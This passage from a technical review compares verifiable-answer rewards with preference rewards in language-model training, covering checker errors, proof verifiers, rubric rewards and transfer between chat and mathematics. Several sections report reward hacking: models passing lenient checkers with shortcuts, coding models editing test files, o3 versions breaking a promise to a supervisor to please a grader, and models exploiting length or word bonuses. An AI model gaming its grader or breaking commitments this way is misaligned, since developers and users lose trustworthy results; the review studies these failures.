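| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The gain was 6 to 10 points on HardVerify-Math, but on the three ordinary benchmarks it averaged only 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The team had chosen training problems that the program was known to misjudge. Wrong rejections probably matter little for problems with plain numerical answers.

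### Wrong answers that pass

Programs that check mathematical answers against a reference rarely accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, cites a precision of at least 99 per cent, meaning at least 99 of every 100 accepted answers are right. There are exceptions, such as a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

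Tests for computer programs are more often too lenient. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

How much a checker's errors harm training depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40 per cent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH500, against 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a sound checker.

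*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a subtler shortcut in tasks that ask models to find logical rules. For example, a task might label some objects "yes" and others "no" and ask for a rule that explains the labels. If the checker tests only whether the rule gives the right labels, a model can pass by listing the "yes" objects. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, both trained with RLVR, used such shortcuts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not. Those models differ in many ways, but in controlled training runs, the lenient checker produced the shortcut. A stricter checker removed it by requiring the rule to hold in a logically equivalent version of the task, where a list of the original objects fails.

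Researchers disagree about how much of this cheating comes from RLVR itself. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views: that models inherit it from pretraining and checker errors do little harm, or that reinforcement learning amplifies it. The random and "python" experiments suggest that both can be right, depending on the error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the second view for lenient checkers. It compares them with an exact reward on tasks whose rules a program can apply in full. One lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeat.

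Developers can't rely on the training data to reveal wrong answers that pass the check, because each one is recorded as a success. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect these errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct responses. They propose auditing some responses separately and using the results to correct the training updates.

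### Proofs and the return of the learned judge

DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them, but it went back to using one for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, proofs with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs scored 0.

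They then trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and predicts the expert's score. Its reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the prediction. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

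The verifier's score becomes the reward for a prover, which writes a proof and then grades it. For output in the right format, the prover's reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score, $s'$ the prover's own score, and $m$ the quality of its self-assessment. With a worthless proof, the prover earns up to 0.24 for admitting the flaws and nothing for claiming perfection. With a half-right proof, it earns up to 0.62 for honesty and at most 0.50 for overclaiming. Only a complete proof that it correctly recognises as complete earns 1, so the best strategy is to find the faults and fix them before answering.

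As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples. DeepSeekMath-V2 generated many verifier reports on each new proof and used further model runs to check them. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely.

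The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's scores. They required a lot of computation, with up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 checks of each candidate proof.

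*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single check by a model is not enough to verify a proof. The study tested six general-purpose models on human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6 to 87.7 per cent. Changing the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27 points. Models sometimes repeated a faulty step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves without noting the gap.

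Suppose a judge is right about 88 per cent of correct proofs and 88 per cent of incorrect ones, and one proof in twenty is correct. Then only 28 per cent of the proofs it accepts are correct. Repeated checks help only if they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges made so many of the same errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones. The automatic labelling in DeepSeekMath-V2 has the same weakness, because it does not count a flaw that every run misses.

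### Formal proofs

A formal proof checker removes the need for a learned judge. In a language such as Lean, the model writes both the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program checks whether every step follows from the rules, rejecting an invalid proof even if it is well written.

The remaining risk is that the theorem is misstated. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement expresses the intended problem. If a translator mistakenly requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, anything about that number can be proved. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

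The risk of mistranslating a statement into formal language is much easier to manage than the risk of a learned verifier being wrong, which arises with every new proof. A person can check each formal statement once, and training can then score any number of proofs of it. Producing those statements is harder, because automatic translation still struggles with the range and ambiguity of ordinary mathematical writing, as Naik and colleagues point out.

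### What models learn about being graded

Even an accurate checker may teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of what the user or developer wants. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed.

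In one experiment, researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for a coding task.

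| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as afterwards, so the documents did not cause the cheating. The 9 per cent is striking because the model still favoured the grader in that condition, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Tests with harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend over four versions of the model, though it was clearer on some tasks than others. The model's preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

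Højmark and colleagues describe the run as focused on capabilities, without safety training, but do not report its mix of rewards. The invented documents describe the grader as an RLVR grader, but that isn't evidence of how o3 was actually trained. The result is therefore evidence from a single run about reinforcement learning in general, and can't be attributed to verifiable rewards.

The same study has more direct evidence from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RLVR on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. When the documents gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences on one point of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for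 the original. So RLVR with a checker that a model can cheat may make the model respond more to its grader's preferences. The experiment did not include a checker that is hard to cheat, or a preference reward model, which is also a grader that a model can learn to satisfy.

### Compared with a preference reward model

An answer checker is harder to exploit with flattery and padding than a preference reward model. A long, friendly solution to the clips problem that ends in the wrong answer, 144, may score well with the reward model, but it earns no reward from the checker.

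The checker rewards only the final answer. A clear derivation, a lucky guess and a solution that changes language halfway through all earn the same reward if they end in the correct answer, 72. One result was that R1-Zero's answers were hard to read. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, GRPO gets no training signal from them, although a preference judge could still rank them by clarity.

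A checking program is also easier to repair once someone finds the fault, as the stricter test for logical rules showed. By contrast, *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained LLM judges to reject meaningless text that had fooled them. The retraining prevented the training collapses that this text had caused, but a new search found other strings that the judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

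## Whether gains carry over between chat and reasoning

Checking answers and scoring preferences reward different things, but gains from one kind of training might still carry over to the other. A model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics could also plan a better essay, and one that learns to explain itself clearly could make fewer mistakes. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by training the same model on chat alone, on mathematics alone and on both.

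### Training on one task and testing on the other

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used online DPO, with the same chat reward model and answer checker as in the comparison of offline and online training. GPT-4o judged responses on the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | MATH500 (%) | AMC23 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
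| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered its MATH500 score by 12.4 points, about a quarter of the original. Mathematics training raised MATH500 by 11.3 points and AlpacaEval 2 by only 4.2. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that nothing transfers, which is slightly too strong because mathematics training also raised Arena-Hard by 7.1 points. However, Arena-Hard includes mathematics and coding prompts, so some of that gain may reflect better mathematics rather than transfer to chat.

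Training on chat and mathematics together kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and did slightly better in chat than chat training alone. But the mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts and the chat-only run used 1,000, so the small lead doesn't show that mathematics training helped chat.

### The effect of order

When chat training came second, it erased all the model's gains in mathematics. Its MATH500 score fell from 58.7 to 33.3, slightly lower than after chat training alone. When chat training came first, the MATH500 score recovered from 35.0 to 54.7 in the second stage, and chat scores also rose, by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.9 on Arena-Hard.

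Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain enough mathematics and code for training on checked answers to raise scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since mathematics training that started from the original model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4.2 points.

The training settings may also have contributed to the asymmetry. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was ten times weaker in the chat stage ($\beta = 0.01$) than in the mathematics stage ($\beta = 0.1$), so chat training could change the model more. But the mixed run also used the weaker penalty and still reached 57.3 on MATH500. A weak penalty seems to do little harm as long as mathematics problems remain in the training data. DeepSeek-R1's last stage likewise mixed the two kinds of reward without lowering the model's AIME score.

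### Whether length bias caused the loss in mathematics

One possible cause is the reward model's bias towards long responses. Responses grew longer during chat training, and Lanchantin and colleagues believe the model was exploiting this bias. They adjusted for length when choosing which version of the model to keep, but not in the training reward. The original model's shorter mathematics solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so training it to write longer responses in general could plausibly have lowered accuracy. The researchers did not test this, for example by repeating the run with a reward that ignores length.

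A second cross-task experiment suggests that longer responses alone don't have this effect. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran 120 updates of GRPO on chat, on mathematics, or on alternating batches of the two. WildBench, one of their chat benchmarks, uses 1,024 prompts from real users and scores responses from −100 to 100 by comparing them with GPT-4's.

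| Training | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.0 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| SFT, then chat | 18.8 | 46.7 | 33.2 |
| SFT, then mathematics | 21.5 | 25.3 | −7.4 |
| SFT, then both | 21.4 | 36.6 | 28.8 |

Chat training made responses 166 words longer on average, yet the MATH500 score rose. This model was initially very weak at mathematics, but the result was similar with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Lanchantin and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on Gemini's responses lowered its MATH500 score from 45.2 to 28.8, and GRPO on chat prompts then raised it to 50.6.

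Chat rewards therefore don't always damage mathematics. The two studies used different reward models and algorithms, and Lanchantin and colleagues also trained for much longer. Their chat run went through 1,000 prompts up to 48 times, while Bhaskar and colleagues went through about 7,500 once. A longer run gives a model more opportunity to exploit its reward model, but neither study isolated the cause of the difference in results. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested only one 8B model with one reward model, so the drop in mathematics performance may be larger or smaller in other setups.

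The studies agree more closely on whether gains in reasoning carry over to chat. Training on mathematics did little to raise the chat scores of models that could already hold a conversation. It may help a pretrained model more. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that another group had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.5 for the pretrained model and 37.1 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On WildBench it scored 4.9, well below the instruction-tuned version's 22.2. Training on mathematics may teach a pretrained model to give complete answers, which helps in chat up to a point.

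Both studies also found that mixing the rewards works. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed, the mixed run produced almost the full gain in mathematics but only about half the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

### Instructions that a program can check

Since mathematics training did so little for chat, researchers have tried to make chat easier to check. The simplest way is to reward constraints that a program can test, as Tülu 3 did with the constraints in IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that many models have learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint without learning to follow precise instructions in general. They built IFBench, a test with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. For training, they wrote another 29 types and combined several constraints in one prompt.

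Applying GRPO to the DPO-trained 8B Tülu 3 model raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar constraints. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on a maximum of three, even though the test prompts have no more than three.

However, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a loss of over a third, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe it as slight. GSM8K fell by only 1.1 points. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The checking program gives full reward to a useless recipe if it repeats no words, so Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference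 reward to balance the checks.

Training with preference rewards can instead weaken instruction following. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama on chat, its IFEval score fell from 70.8 to 61.2. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric covers more than a set of programmatic checks can. It lists what a good response to one particular prompt should contain, and an LLM judge decides whether each item is present. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method for questions in medicine and science. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric of about seven items, labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, the reward is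 the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. If the only item checks for the right answer, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe approach is to give about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. A response that uses the right formula and the patient's data but recommends the full dose might meet one essential and one important item, for a reward of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. The judge can credit the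 calculation and still penalise the dangerous advice.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In their best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with doctors' rubrics, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In another experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench, tested on 1,000 other prompts, and separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

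| What the judge used | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

About two thirds of the 12-point gain came from giving the judge a reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added the rest. Fixed rubrics with general items such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each question. The HealthBench gains may be somewhat inflated, because the test also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The GPQA gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem, because the questions have fixed answers.

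*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to general instructions. A language model turns each instruction into a checklist and writes a small program for any item that code can check. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses ranked by these checklists raised its scores, in relative terms, by 5.4 per cent on FollowBench and 6.9 per cent on InFoBench, which both test instruction following, and by 6.4 per cent on Arena-Hard.

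The claim in the title may depend on the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the checklist-trained model scored 40.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.6 on WildBench. Their own model, trained from the same base with a strong reward model, scored 41.6 and 37.4. But their model had also learned from Gemini's responses, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that used exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. In that study, using both worked better than using either alone.

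### Reasoning before a chat response

RLVR also trained models to reason at length before they answer. Chat training can do this without checkable answers by having the model write out its reasoning first and scoring only the response that follows.

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) used iterative preference optimisation to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write out thoughts before responding. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, each with its own thoughts, and a reward model scored only the responses, not the thoughts. The best and worst responses, with their thoughts, became a DPO pair. Before training, asking the model for thoughts lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 17.3. After training, it scored 52.5, compared with 48.4 for a model trained the same way without thoughts. On Arena-Hard, the two models scored 37.3 and 33.0. The gains extended to subjects such as marketing, health and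 translation.

The 4.1-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is the gap between the models' best rounds. In the fourth and last round, the lead was 2.4 points. The thoughts got 30 to 61 per cent shorter over the four rounds, depending on the initial prompt, whereas R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer.

None of this improved the model's mathematics. When asked for only the final number, the original model solved 69.7 per cent of GSM8K problems. Preference training without thoughts lowered this to 51.3 per cent, and the models trained with thoughts did worse still. Only 2.2 per cent of the training prompts were mathematical, and the reward model could not reliably check the answers.

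Bhaskar and colleagues used online reinforcement learning to train models that think before responding. The models first learned the format from examples written by Gemini, then trained with GRPO on real users' prompts, with a reward model scoring only the final response. For every thinking model, they trained a matching one that responded directly. The table gives the average of three chat benchmarks: WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and a newer version of Arena-Hard.

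| Starting model | After GRPO, responding directly | After GRPO, thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Thinking added 3 to 8 points in each case. The reward model contributed more, since GRPO without thinking raised the instruction-tuned Llama from 18.5 to 35.8. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the thinking version of the pretrained Llama to the direct one 62 per cent of the time. This agrees with the benchmarks, but the sample is small.

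The thoughts were short, averaging about 260 tokens in one of the Llama models, compared with more than 10,000 tokens per response for Olmo 3's reasoning models. Cutting them below 128 tokens lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, while pushing them past 512 raised it only to 37.5. The reward model was apparently bad at judging the thoughts themselves, since the average over all seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4 when it scored them along with the response.

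Again, the benefit did not extend to mathematics. After GRPO on chat, the thinking and direct versions of three of the four models scored within a point of each other on MATH500. For the fourth, the instruction-tuned Llama, the direct version scored 5.4 points higher.

Thinking may also help a model exploit a faulty reward. Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately added a bonus for using the word "absolutely". After 70 updates, the word appeared in 96 per cent of the thinking model's responses and 19 per cent of the direct model's. By 100 updates, both were at about 95 per cent. With the normal reward, the thinking model praised its own work more and ended more often with an offer to keep the conversation going, while the direct model used more bullet points.

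### Ranking by correctness first

Most of these methods apply checks to some prompts and preferences to others. Both can also apply to the same response, but simply adding the two scores together did not help Lambert and colleagues on GSM8K. In *G3PO*, a paper from late 2026, Pronesti and colleagues rank the responses instead. Correct responses come first and incorrect ones after them, and a process reward model, which scores the reasoning steps, decides the order within each group. The response in position $\rho$ out of $G$ gets the advantage

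$$\hat{A} = 2 - (\rho - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

In the clips problem, the three correct attempts out of eight would get +2, +1.43 and +0.86, so training favours the best-reasoned one, while GRPO treats all three alike. The five wrong attempts would get +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2, so training still slightly encourages the best-reasoned wrong attempt, although never as much as a correct one. Unlike GRPO, the method also provides a training signal when all eight attempts are right. However, when all eight are wrong, the most convincing one gets the full +2.

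Pronesti and colleagues compared different ways of combining the two scores by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems and averaging the results over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH500 (%) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4 | 28.0 |
| Correctness only | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| Sum of the two, equal weights | 67.8 | 37.5 |
| Sum of the two, 80 per cent correctness | 68.1 | 39.5 |
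| Correctness first, then process score | 70.3 | 42.1 |

The equal sum was no better on average than correctness alone, while ranking by correctness first gained 4.7 points. These are single runs, but the method also helped in medicine. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with it scored 65.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions, against 62.7 with GRPO on correctness. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, it scored 59.5 against 57.7. It also scored higher on open-ended medical questions graded by rubric, 48.1 against 45.4, although it was trained only on multiple-choice ones.

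The ranking limits the damage from an exploitable reward model but doesn't prevent the exploitation. When Pronesti and colleagues trained three times as long, responses became 1.9 times as long and process scores rose, while accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 points for GRPO on the summed rewards. An error in the checking program does more harm under the ranking than when the rewards are summed, because a correct response marked wrong ranks below every response marked right, however good its reasoning.

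*G3PO* does not test chat, and its second score rates the quality of reasoning rather than what users like. It is therefore evidence for a way of combining rewards, but doesn't establish that the same model would become a better assistant.

### What still needs preferences

A program can check a condolence letter's length and whether it names the dead person, but not whether it sounds sincere. A rubric can include an item on tone, but an LLM then has to judge whether the letter meets it, and that judgement is another form of preference. Someone also has to choose the rubric's items and their weights. In a rubric for medical answers, for example, they have to decide how much a warning about overdose should count compared with a correct calculation.

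Other requests call for judgement about what the user would want. In the tiramisu example, a good assistant has to weigh following an awkward rule against giving a usable recipe, and checking only whether it followed the rule can't show whether it weighed them well.

Another difficulty is that some tasks have many good answers. A program can compare a holiday plan with a reference plan, but a different plan may be just as good. One group trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for word overlap with reference responses, which a program can compute exactly. Bhaskar and colleagues tested that model, and it scored 17.4 on AlpacaEval 2, while their own direct-response model, trained from the same pretrained model with a preference reward, scored 29.8.

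People's preferences also vary with the request. In the blind comparison, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B often gave very short responses, such as a bare list of places to visit. People usually liked it less for this, but on some mathematics questions they preferred the short response.
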